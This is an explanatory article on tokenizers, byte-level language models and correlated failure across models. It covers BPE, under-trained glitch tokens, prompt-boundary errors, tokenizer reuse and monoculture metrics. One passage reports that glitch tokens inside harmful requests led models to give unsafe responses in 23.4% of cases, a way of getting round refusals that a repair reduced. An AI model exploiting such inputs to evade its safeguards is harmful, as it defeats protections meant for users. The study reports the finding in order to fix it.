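# Byte-level language models and the loss of tokenizer-specific failures

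## Tokens, bytes and the concern about shared failure

A large language model is a computer program trained to predict text. Nearly all such models receive text as a sequence of tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and are called subword models. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens before the model receives it. It can only produce tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which typically has between 30,000 and 300,000 entries. Developers often build their own vocabularies, so OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models can split the same sentence in different places.

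A much smaller group of models, called byte-level models, has no learned vocabulary. They read and write bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text. Google's ByT5 is a well-known early example. Supporters expect byte-level models to avoid a class of errors that vocabularies cause. But if every developer switched, their models would differ in one less way and might more often make the same mistakes as one another. Whether that would happen, and how much it would matter, depends on how text gets into a model.

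### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

The most common method is byte-pair encoding (BPE). Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a way to compress data, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language. Translation systems at the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and no good way to handle any others. BPE starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The developer chooses only the number of merges, and the size of the vocabulary is that number plus the number of starting characters.

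A toy corpus from Sennrich and colleagues has four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The table below omits the marker that their procedure puts at the end of each word.

| Merge | Pair | Count | low | lower | newest | widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | l o w | l o w e r | n e w e s t | w i d e s t |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w es t | w i d es t |
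| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo w | lo w e r | n e w est | w i d est |

The program first merges the pair "e + s", which occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". The pair "s + t" also occurs nine times, and the program breaks the tie by taking the pair it counted first. The fourth merge joins "lo" and "w" into "low".

To cut new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lowest" never occurs in the corpus, but four merges turn it into "low" + "est", two pieces the model was trained on.

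A different corpus gives different merges. In a second toy example from Sennrich and colleagues, which uses the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", the first four merges produce "low" and "er" but not "est". This vocabulary splits "lower" into two tokens, "low" + "er", while the vocabulary from the table splits it into three, "low" + "e" + "r". For "lowest", the table's vocabulary needs two tokens and the second example's needs four.

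Real vocabularies diverge for the same reason and for several others. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 language models that are identical except that each uses a different existing tokenizer. The vocabularies differ in size, with 50,257 entries for OpenAI's GPT-2, 128,256 for Llama-3.2 and about 256,000 for Google's Gemma-2. Their entries also depend on the text used to train the tokenizer. A tokenizer trained on web pages full of the typo "teh" is more likely to give it its own entry than one trained on edited prose. Developers also add rules that apply before BPE starts. GPT-4's tokenizer breaks long numbers into groups of three digits, so "1337" becomes "133" and "7", while Qwen-3's splits every number into single digits.

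One of their examples is the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (day count), typed with a spacing error. The tokenizer of mBERT, an older multilingual model from Google, splits it into "gün", "s", "ay" and "ısı". Llama-3.2's splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". Both produce four pieces, but only mBERT's keeps "gün", the word for "day", whole. Some developers reuse an existing tokenizer, which limits this variety. Meta's OPT models, for example, reused GPT-2's.

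### Bytes and UTF-8

UTF-8 is the standard way to store text as bytes. It encodes every character in Unicode, the international catalogue of writing systems, as one to four bytes. The first 128 characters, which include the unaccented Latin letters, the digits and common punctuation, take one byte each. For example, the Latin letter "a" is byte 97.

The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" in most fonts, but it is a separate Unicode character, number 1072. UTF-8 stores it as two bytes, 208 and 176. The leading bits of the first byte mark the start of a two-byte character, and the leading bits of the second mark it as a continuation, so a program that starts reading mid-text can find where a character begins. Most Chinese characters take three bytes.

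The same content therefore makes a longer sequence in some scripts than in others, as Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues point out in *Between words and characters* (2021). For ByT5, Altıntaş and colleagues counted 4.40 byte tokens per English word and 7.72 per Farsi word.

GPT-2 and many later models use "byte-level BPE", but despite the name they are subword models. The merging procedure starts from bytes instead of characters, and the model still receives merged tokens, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. ByT5 does no merging, and its vocabulary has 259 entries: the 256 byte values and three special symbols.

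A byte-level BPE tokenizer can encode any text if its starting vocabulary contains all 256 byte values. But *TokEval* (2026), a suite of tests for tokenizers, describes training software that starts with only the bytes found in the training sample, so the resulting tokenizer cannot represent any other byte.

### From tokens to predictions

A neural network computes with numbers, so every token has an ID, which is its position in the vocabulary. The ID selects one row of the embedding table, which has a row of numbers, learned in training, for each vocabulary entry. The network takes this row as its input. If "dogs" is an entry, the network gets a single row, and the lookup doesn't show that the word has four letters or ends in "s". If the vocabulary has only "dog" and "s", the network gets two rows and can reuse what it has learned about "dog", but it has to infer the plural from the combination.

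The table can be big. At 2,048 numbers per row, Llama-3.2's vocabulary needs about 263 million numbers and ByT5's needs about half a million.

At its output, the model gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) writes this as p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far. To generate text, a program picks one entry, appends it and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Two subword models with different vocabularies assign probabilities to different lists of tokens, which makes their predictions awkward to compare or combine.

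Bits per byte gets around part of this problem. The error on one token, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/4 costs two. Adding up the bits over a text and dividing by B, the number of UTF-8 bytes in it, gives

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Fewer bits mean better predictions. Suppose one model splits "lower" into "low" + "e" + "r" and gives the three correct tokens probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2. Another splits it into "low" + "er" and gives each token a probability of 1/4. The whole word takes four bits under either model. The first model scores better per token, at 1.33 bits against 2, but only because its tokenizer makes smaller pieces. Since the word is five bytes long, both models score 0.8 bits per byte.

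*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses this measure in 25 comparisons of models whose tokenizers differ in one setting. Training the tokenizer on English alone caused the largest change, raising the average error over 31 languages.

The measure does not make every comparison fair. If a tokenizer deletes certain bytes, such as the carriage returns in computer code, its model is not scored on them, and *TokEval* warns that the resulting figures are too low. Models also learn from different amounts of text, because researchers usually train them on equal numbers of tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues found that 100 billion tokens amount to about 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5's tokenizer but 471 for Gemma-2's, so the byte-level model learns from less than a quarter as much text.

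### Algorithmic monoculture

The concern that similar systems fail together predates the current interest in byte-level models. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single pathogen can attack a whole field of one crop. The paper shows that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse overall even without a comparable shock.

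In a model of hiring, two firms choose from the same pool of candidates, one after the other in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on the rankings, the algorithm can be the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, even though the two firms together would hire better people if both used their own evaluators. The firm that hires second always gets the second name on a shared ranking, but when two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, it gets its own first choice, who is on average a better hire.

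This harm comes from competition over candidates, and it may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. Language models that answer questions mostly don't compete for anything scarce, so only the simpler idea about correlated errors applies to them.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea of monoculture from identical systems to similar ones. Its component-sharing hypothesis is that if deployed systems share components, such as training data or an underlying model, more people will experience failures from every system they deal with. For example, every company's software might wrongly reject the same job applicant.

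Their experiments support this only in part. On credit and census data, models trained on exactly the same examples generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source. Sharing a pretrained model did not consistently have this effect, and in the image experiments the models that did not share one had the most failures in common. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) nevertheless starts from the tendency toward shared failure and studies how far several models trained from a single dataset can avoid failing on the same inputs. A tokenizer is also a component that models can share, but neither paper examines it as one.

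Using a second language model to check the first helps little if both go wrong on the same input. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes this point about layered safety designs, whose reliability depends on the layers failing under different conditions. It also cites evidence that models from different providers pick identical wrong answers more often than chance. Models therefore already fail less independently than people might hope, even though most still have their own vocabularies.

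### The argument in five premises

If shared components lead to shared failures, a common byte alphabet might too. Nobody seems to have published the full argument, so the version below is a reconstruction. Here, a "model family" means the models from one developer that share a tokenizer and most of their training recipe.

1. Vocabularies differ between model families.
2. These differences make models from different families fail on different inputs.
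3. Byte-level models remove those failures.
4. Nothing equally varied replaces them.
5. Byte-level models become the norm.

Therefore joint failure, the event that several models all get the same input wrong, becomes more common.

The failures in premise 2 are vocabulary-specific, meaning that one particular vocabulary causes them and models with a different vocabulary don't have them. For example, an under-trained token, an entry that rarely appeared in training, can trigger erratic output. Another vocabulary may not contain that entry.

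Developers of byte-level models advertise something close to Premise 3. *EvaByte*, an announcement of one such model by HKUNLP, a language-processing group at the University of Hong Kong, lists "avoiding tokenizer quirks" among the model's advantages.

Premise 4 rests on the fact that UTF-8 is the same for everyone. Mielke and colleagues see it as a fixed tokenization in its own right. Byte-level models can still differ, for instance in their training data or in how they group bytes internally, but according to the premise, these differences do not produce new failures as varied as the tokenizer-specific ones.

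Premise 5 is a forecast. In October 2026 nearly all large language models still read subword tokens.

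## How a fixed vocabulary causes failures

The second premise, that different vocabularies make models fail on different inputs, is true of only some tokenizer errors. Under-trained tokens, for instance, are different strings in different vocabularies, but any subword model can have trouble with spelling. Switching to bytes could therefore reduce the diversity of failures only by removing the errors that differ between vocabularies.

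### Under-trained tokens

Developers usually train the tokenizer separately, on a smaller sample of text than they use for the model. If the sample contains strings that are rare in the model's training data, those strings can get vocabulary entries that hardly ever appear during the model's training. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced some of these entries in StarCoder2, a code model with public tokenizer data, to their sources. Several came from a single document that uses run-together Lorem ipsum text to show how long a Java variable name can be. "Ostschwizertütsch", a word for a Swiss German dialect, came from the word list of a Wordle game.

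BPE adds more such entries because it keeps every intermediate piece after merging it into a longer one. GPT-2's vocabulary contains the username "TheNitromeFan" and therefore also the fragment "TheNitrome", which rarely occurs without "Fan" after it. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome. With a space before the name, the tokenizer split it into "Nit" and "rome", and the model gave a suitable answer. Without the space, "TheNitrome" became a single token and the model wrote about curry dishes.

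Land and Bartolo search a model's parameters for under-trained tokens. A model has an embedding table for its input and a table for its output, each with one row of numbers per vocabulary entry. Some models use the same table for both.

When the input table is separate from the output table, the prediction error changes a token's row only if that token appears in the training text. The row of a token that never appears stays at its small starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the developers apply weight decay, as many do, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step. A row with a small norm is therefore a sign of little training.

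The output table works differently, because every training step lowers the scores of all the tokens that were not the correct one. Tokens that are never correct receive similar changes, and their rows end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the output rows of entries known to be unused, such as placeholders, to get a reference row u. For an entry i with output row eᵢ, they then compute the cosine distance

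C(i) = 1 − (eᵢ · u) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖u‖).

A distance near zero means that the entry's row points in nearly the same direction as the rows of unused entries. Entries are ranked by this distance if the model shares one table between input and output, and by the length of their input rows if it has two separate tables.

The ranking has no natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo take the most suspicious 2% of entries and test each one with prompts that should make the model repeat it. They count an entry as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt. They leave out fragments of characters and entries that the tokenizer can never produce.

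"Fishing for Magikarp" tested its indicators of under-trained tokens on OLMo v1.7, an Allen Institute for AI model for which counts of each token in the training data were available. The indicators correlated strongly with these counts. Prompting the model with all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained. Prompting it with only the top 2%, as ranked by the indicators, confirmed 175, so the shortcut misses few.

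The table below gives some of their results, without the leading spaces that many of these entries have.

| Model | Vocabulary entries | Confirmed / tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 / 999 | RandomRedditor |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 / 999 | SolidGoldMagikarp |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 14 / 993 | FFIRMED |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 / 639 | Mediabestanden |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 / 2,540 | ForCanBeConverted |
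| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 / 2,966 | ForCanBeConvertedToF |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 / 5,117 | ICTOGRAM |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 / 5,117 | stockfotografie |

Confirmed entries typically make up 0.1 to 1% of a vocabulary. The two Gemma models share a vocabulary, but one has four times as many confirmed entries as the other, so the vocabulary alone does not determine how many entries fail.

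The vocabulary determines which strings can fail. Land and Bartolo asked models with unpublished weights to repeat suspicious strings. Claude 2.1 failed on some entries from Claude 2's tokenizer, but none of these strings caused failures in the Claude 3 models, which seem to use a different one. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many entries from the GPT-4 vocabulary. GPT-4o, which has a new vocabulary, failed on new strings, several of them apparently from Chinese advertisements.

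Current models still fail on some entries in their vocabularies. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and Google's Gemma 4, to repeat every entry, spell it and count its characters. The share of entries on which a model failed at least one task ranged from 11.9% for Qwen3.8 to 19.5% for the older Mistral 7B. The models failed to repeat 6.8 to 9.6% of entries.

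These rates are far higher than Land and Bartolo's, but the test is much easier to fail because the repeated string has to match byte for byte and the test includes the character fragments that Land and Bartolo left out. The higher rates are therefore not evidence that vocabularies have got worse.

For five of the models, Tang and colleagues tested 2,000 failing entries per model in more practical tasks: answering questions about a named thing, copying text and completing code. The models failed at least one task on 70.7% of the entries. They gave unsafe responses to 23.4% of harmful requests that contained failing entries.

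Tang and colleagues propose a repair that leaves the model and the text unchanged. It searches for the smaller entries that work best and add up to the same string as a failing entry, then replaces the failing entry's ID with theirs. This fixed 85% of failing entries on average and reduced unsafe responses to 6.1%. Since the characters stay the same, most of these failures must come from the entry, not the string. Splitting entries into single characters or bytes, with no search, fixed only about half of them in three models. But subword models are trained on little text in that form, so this result is weak evidence about models trained on bytes.

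In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) analysed the output table of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b without running the model, and identified "植物百科通", a Chinese string already known to cause glitches. In Gemma-2-2B, Miyashita found a tight cluster of old spellings with the long s ("ſ") and interpreted it as a sign that the training data contained many historical documents. The spellings may instead cluster because they are under-trained. Land and Bartolo found many under-trained entries with this letter in the first Gemma models, and by their account under-trained rows should cluster too. In that case, the old books may have been mostly in the tokenizer's training data rather than the model's.

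Under-trained tokens are therefore the clearest vocabulary-specific failure. A model without the entry receives the same string as other, usually better-trained tokens.

### The prompt boundary problem

If a prompt ends where the tokenizer would not normally split the text, the tokenizer has to split it there anyway, and the model receives a sequence of tokens that its training text does not contain. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the prompt boundary problem.

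*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a language that has only the letters A and B. An A is followed by another A with probability 3/4 and by a B with probability 1/4. The vocabulary is "AA", "A" and "B", and the tokenizer works from left to right and always merges two neighbouring As. In the training text, the token "A" is therefore always followed by a B.

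If a user types "A", the tokenizer produces the token "A", and a perfectly trained model assigns a probability of 0 to the next letter being A, when the correct value is 3/4. If the user types "AA", the model gives the correct probability. The next token is "AA" with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 or "A" with probability 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, which add up to 3/4. With "AAA", which becomes "AA" + "A", the probability is 0 again. These errors come only from where the prompt ends, since the model has learned the token sequences perfectly.

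Real models give such continuations a very low probability instead of zero. In a test by Hayase and colleagues, typing part of the word "world" made a small version of OLMo 2 much less likely to complete it. After "Hello", the model gave the token " world" a probability of 3%. After "Hello wor", which becomes "Hello" + " wor", it gave "ld" about 0.05%.

A space at the end of a prompt has the same effect. Most vocabularies attach the space to the word that follows, as in " world", so a separate space token rarely comes before an ordinary word in training. This is why users are often told not to end a prompt with a space.

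An English prompt that ends with a complete word and no space usually ends at a token boundary. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where a prompt can end with a complete word or punctuation mark and still stop inside a token. Chinese has no spaces between words, and 14 to 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token in the seven tokenizers compared. In German, a token can cross the boundary between two parts of a compound. One tokenizer splits "Eigelb" (egg yolk) into "E", "igel" and "b", so a prompt that ends after "Ei" (egg) stops inside the token "igel". In program code, a single token can contain several punctuation marks, such as "():" in Python. For six of the seven tokenizers, at least half of the positions after a punctuation mark were inside a token.

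Xu and colleagues then gave models a sentence or a piece of code to repeat, together with the start of the repetition, which ended either at a natural boundary inside a token or at the token boundary just before it. When it ended inside a token, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 94% to 15% in Chinese, from 89% to 16% in German and from 88% to 5% in code. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that larger models have learned their tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly, and so assign the correct continuation a lower probability.

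Those accuracies apply only to prompts that end inside a token. Chat applications mostly avoid the problem because special tokens separate the user's text from the reply, and some algorithms correct it during generation. The problem matters most for code completion, where people often stop typing in the middle of a name.

All subword models have this problem, but the prompts that trigger it depend on the vocabulary. In German, 38% of word boundaries fell inside a token for Llama 3, but only 3% for Gemma.

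### Hidden spelling

Because a token's ID does not show its letters, a subword model has to learn each token's spelling separately, using its training text. CUTE, a 2024 benchmark by Edman, Schmid and Fraser, tests this knowledge with spelling and character-editing tasks, such as removing a letter from a word.

Models do learn a good deal of spelling. Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which language models learned the characters in their tokens, especially at larger scale. In the recent spelling test by Tang and colleagues, all ten models could both repeat and spell at least 86% of their vocabulary, and the best, Qwen3.8, reached 90%. Each model repeated correctly but misspelled between 2.7 and 4.5% of entries. The entries include unusual fragments and strings of punctuation as well as words. The test involves nothing harder than spelling, so it may be a poor guide to how well models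 edit text.

Increasing model size reduces these failures somewhat. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B use the same vocabulary, and 12.9% of entries failed repetition or spelling with the 8B model, compared with 10.5% with the 70B model.

Counting letters seems to be a partly separate difficulty from spelling. Between 15% and 29% of the failing entries failed only the length task. The model could spell these strings but not say how long they were, so receiving the letters directly would not necessarily fix these failures.

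Spelling is hidden in all subword models, because any vocabulary entry longer than one character hides its letters. The choice of vocabulary only changes which letters are grouped together. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) lists arithmetic among the abilities that a tokenizer can affect. Arithmetic depends more on the vocabulary than spelling does, because tokenizers group digits differently.

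### Fragmentation

A small change to a word can change how it is split into tokens. The vocabulary built from Sennrich and colleagues' four-word toy corpus splits "lowest" into "low" + "est". If someone types "lowset", the merges that build "est" no longer apply, and the word is split into "low" + "s" + "e" + "t".

The second toy vocabulary has no entry for "est", so it splits "lowest" into "low" + "e" + "s" + "t". The typo only changes the order of the last three tokens, so it alters the input less than it does with the first vocabulary.

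A real typo changes both the text and the tokens, which makes it hard to tell the two effects apart. An experiment by Tang and colleagues changes only the tokens. Before developing their repair, they tried deleting the merges that produce failing entries, but this also affected ordinary words that need the same merges. In Qwen3.8, "Infrastructure" is normally one token, but the tokenizer must form the failing entry "rastructure" to build it. Deleting that merge split the word into three tokens, and the model then failed at least one of the three tasks on a word it had previously handled correctly.

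After the deletion, Qwen3.8 failed on 6.5% of the entries it had handled correctly before, and Llama 3.1 8B failed on 9.7%. Both figures include entries whose tokens didn't change, so the failure rate among words that were split differently must be higher.

Xu and colleagues cite evidence that models still understand words split in unusual ways, such as "cat" split into three letters. Repeating, spelling and counting all require handling characters exactly, so fragmentation may affect these tasks more than it affects understanding of meaning. The 14 TokSuite models differ only in their tokenizers, which allows a more direct test of how much typos matter.

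Fragmentation can happen in any subword model. As with prompt boundaries, the vocabulary decides which inputs it affects.

| Failure | What subword models have in common | What depends on the vocabulary | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-trained tokens | Most vocabularies contain some | Which strings can fail | Specific |
| Prompt boundary problem | A forced cut distorts the prediction | Which prompts end inside a token | Common cause, specific cases |
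| Hidden spelling | IDs do not show letters | Which letters share a token | Common |
| Fragmentation | Small changes can replace familiar tokens | Which words break, and into what | Common cause, specific cases |

The last column matters for the argument about joint failure. If two models with different vocabularies both misspell a word because neither receives its letters, switching to bytes could remove that shared failure. With under-trained tokens, switching removes failures that only one of the models has.

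### Reuse of tokenizers

Even tokenizer-specific failures can spread between developers, because many reuse an existing vocabulary. Developers rarely explain this choice, but Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Beyond Text Compression* that the likely reason is the cost of designing and testing a new tokenizer. The table combines their list with examples from Land and Bartolo.

| Original vocabulary | Later models that use or extend it |
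|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | GPT-3 (OpenAI), OPT and RoBERTa (Meta), Phi-2 (Microsoft), GPT-J |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Allen Institute for AI), DCLM |
| Llama (Meta) | Llama 2 (Meta), OpenELM (Apple), Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Llama 3 (Meta), Qwen (Alibaba), StableLM 2 (Stability AI) |

Land and Bartolo confirmed that the vocabulary entry "ForCanBeConverted" is under-trained in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and StableLM 2, which come from three different companies. It was also a candidate for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which mishandled many of the candidate strings.

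However, models with the same vocabulary do not always fail on the same entries. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed failure in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, whose vocabulary it comes from. GPT-NeoX-20B has only 10 confirmed failures, while OLMo v1.7, which uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, has more than 170.

Newer models still reuse vocabularies, at least within companies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation describes a vocabulary that adds a few chat-format tokens to the one used by GPT-4o and o4-mini. Measurements by Xu and colleagues strongly suggest that reuse also continues between companies. In each of six programming languages, Qwen 3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 had exactly the same share of punctuation boundaries inside tokens, from 52.52% in PHP to 68.08% in Python. Three independently built vocabularies would be very unlikely to match to the second decimal place.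 Since Llama 3 and earlier Qwen models both extend GPT-4's vocabulary, the three probably inherited their code tokens from it. Many of the same code prompts are therefore likely to trigger the boundary problem in all three models.

In German, 6.5% of word boundaries fall inside a token for Qwen 3, 8.1% for OLMo 2 and 37.8% for Llama 3. Developers who start from the same vocabulary can add different entries to it, so their models may share failures in code but not in other languages.

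## When losing separate failures makes joint failure more likely

Removing failures cannot by itself make joint failure more common. A joint failure is an input that every model gets wrong, so fixing some of a model's failures can reduce the number of joint failures but never increase it. If joint failure becomes more common after a switch to bytes, at least one model must be failing on inputs it used to get right.

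The three cases below illustrate this with three models and invented numbers. All questions are yes-or-no, so models that get the same question wrong give the same answer. In each case the models end up failing on exactly the same inputs, but the consequences differ.

### Case A: separate defects disappear

All three models fail on the same 5% of inputs, perhaps because their training data has the same gap. On each of the remaining inputs, every model also has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others. If c is the share of inputs with a common failure and s is the chance of a separate one, then

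single-model error = c + (1 − c)s = 9.75%

joint failure = c + (1 − c)s³ = 5.01%.

The correlation between two models' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail together. It equals

(b − e²) / (e(1 − e)),

where e is the single-model error and b is the probability that both models are wrong. Here b = c + (1 − c)s² = 5.24%, which gives a correlation of 0.49.

Now suppose the models switch to bytes and the separate defects disappear, so s = 0. Single-model error falls to 5%, joint failure is also 5%, and the correlation rises to 1. Before the switch, when one model was wrong, a second model was right 46% of the time. Afterwards, the second model is always wrong when the first is. Nobody is worse off, because the errors that the second model used to catch no longer occur.

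Under-trained tokens are the clearest candidates for case A, provided that byte-level models handle the same strings correctly.

Something similar happens when commercial systems improve. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) followed image, speech and text classifiers from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon over three years, with three competing systems for each task. When one system improved, inputs that both competitors also got wrong made up 27% of its earlier errors but, on average, only 10% of the errors it fixed. The updates therefore removed separate failures more readily than shared ones.

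Real updates also introduce new errors. In one year, Amazon's sentiment classifier stopped making errors on 78 inputs that both competitors got wrong, but it began to fail on 78 others that they also got wrong, so the number of joint failures did not change.

### Case B: errors stop being independent

In the second case, 10% of inputs are hard. Each model gets 30% of the hard inputs wrong, independently of the others, and makes no other errors. With h for the share of hard inputs and q for the error rate on them,

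single-model error = hq = 3%

majority wrong = h(3q²(1 − q) + q³) = 2.16%

joint failure = hq³ = 0.27%.

Different vocabularies might help keep models from making such errors on the same inputs. For example, two models may both be unreliable at long multiplication but get different problems wrong because their tokenizers group the digits differently.

If reading the same bytes made all three models fail on the same inputs, all three figures would be 3%. Someone who uses a single model would notice no difference. Someone who takes a majority vote would see more errors, and someone who accepts an answer only when all three models agree would accept eleven times as many wrong answers.

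Complete convergence is an extreme assumption, but even partial convergence can make joint failure much more likely. Suppose the models all succeed or all fail together on a fraction w of the hard inputs and remain independent on the rest. The joint failure rate is then h(wq + (1 − w)q³). With w at 10%, this rate doubles to 0.54%, while the majority vote's error rate rises only from 2.16% to 2.24%. The harm therefore depends heavily on how people combine the models.

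The harm from joint failure also depends on whether supply is limited. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, equally many applicants go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. Answers from language models are not limited in this way. They are more like voice assistants, another example from Toups and colleagues, where a customer needs only one product that works.

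Hedden and Raghavan agree that a varied set of algorithms can benefit from the "wisdom of crowds", but only if the shared algorithm is no more accurate than each of the varied ones. Case B meets this condition because each model's error rate stays at 3%. If the switch to bytes also cut that rate below 2.16%, people who take a majority vote would be better off even though the models would always err together.

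Current models' errors may not be very independent to begin with. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.83 between the errors of 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, or about 0.65 when extreme values count for less.

### Case C: a new common defect

The third case, like the first, has a common failure on 5% of inputs, but the separate defects affect only 1% of the rest. The formulas from case A give a single-model error of 5.95% and joint failure of 5.00%.

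This time the switch removes the separate defects but adds a new one, shared by all three models, on another 0.5% of inputs. For example, all byte-level models might make more errors on scripts whose characters take three bytes each. Each model's error rate falls to 5.5%, while the joint failure rate rises to 5.5%.

Each developer has a good reason to switch because its own model improves. People who compare several models get worse results, because the three separate defects rarely occurred on the same input, while the new defect affects all three models at once. If the new defect affects a share d of inputs, single-model error falls as long as d is below (1 − c)s, which is 0.95%. Joint failure rises once d exceeds (1 − c)s³, or about one input in a million. Almost any new common defect would therefore increase joint failure, even if each model clearly improves.

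This resembles the trade-off that Kleinberg and Raghavan say people commonly associate with monoculture, in which decisions are better in normal conditions but dramatically worse after an unexpected shock.

### The homogenization measure

Bommasani and colleagues measure how far failures concentrate on the same inputs by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the models failed independently. For k models with error rates e₁ to eₖ,

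H = P(all k models fail) / (e₁ × e₂ × … × eₖ).

H is 1 if joint failure is as common as independence predicts, and 0 if the models never all fail on the same input. The division is meant to separate shared failure from inaccuracy, since inaccurate models fail together more often by chance.

The table applies the measure to the three cases.

| Case | Single-model error | Majority wrong | Joint failure | Correlation | H |
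|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 9.75% | 5.69% | 5.01% | 0.49 | 54 |
| A, after | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1 | 400 |
| B, before | 3% | 2.16% | 0.27% | 0.28 | 100 |
| B, after | 3% | 3% | 3% | 1 | 1,111 |
| C, before | 5.95% | 5.03% | 5.00% | 0.83 | 237 |
| C, after | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 1 | 331 |

H rises most steeply in case B, but it also rises sevenfold in case A, where nothing gets worse. Joint failure cannot be more common than single-model error, so for three models with the same error e, H cannot exceed 1/e². That limit is 105 at an error of 9.75% and 400 at 5%. More accurate models can therefore have a higher H even if they share no more failures.

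H is easier to interpret when accuracy stays the same. Accuracy barely changed when Bommasani and colleagues compared models trained on shared samples with models trained on separate ones, so a difference in H had to come from a difference in joint failure. Switching to bytes would probably change accuracy as well.

Bommasani and colleagues also consider dividing joint failure by the error rate of the best model. This ratio ranges from 0 to 1, but it doesn't distinguish the three cases either, because it rises to 1 in all of them.

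### Dependence on a baseline

H compares joint failure with what independent models would produce, but independence can mean several things. Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that any claim that models agree "too much" depends on the researcher's baseline for expected agreement and on which models and questions the researcher samples.

Case B shows why the baseline matters. If the baseline uses only accuracy, two models with 3% error should both be wrong on 0.09% of inputs. Before the switch, they are actually both wrong on 0.9%, ten times as often, even though they fail independently on the hard inputs. The excess arises only because some inputs are harder than others, so it disappears when the baseline accounts for difficulty.

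Jo and colleagues tested this on real models with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Its formula for the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how strongly ability affects the result. The function Φ turns the sum into a probability. Jo and colleagues estimated these quantities from the answers, subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results, and measured how strongly the differences correlated between models.

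One dataset has 72 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and another has 451 models and 11,994 harder questions. When the formula used the same difficulty for every question, the models looked strongly correlated. Letting difficulty vary by question made the correlations much smaller, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) assume that a model that answers incorrectly is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* re-examines their estimates, among others, using a more careful baseline. For each question, it estimates from the other models in the sample how often two wrong answers coincide, so agreement on a wrong option that most models choose counts for less, but the baseline changes with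 the sample.

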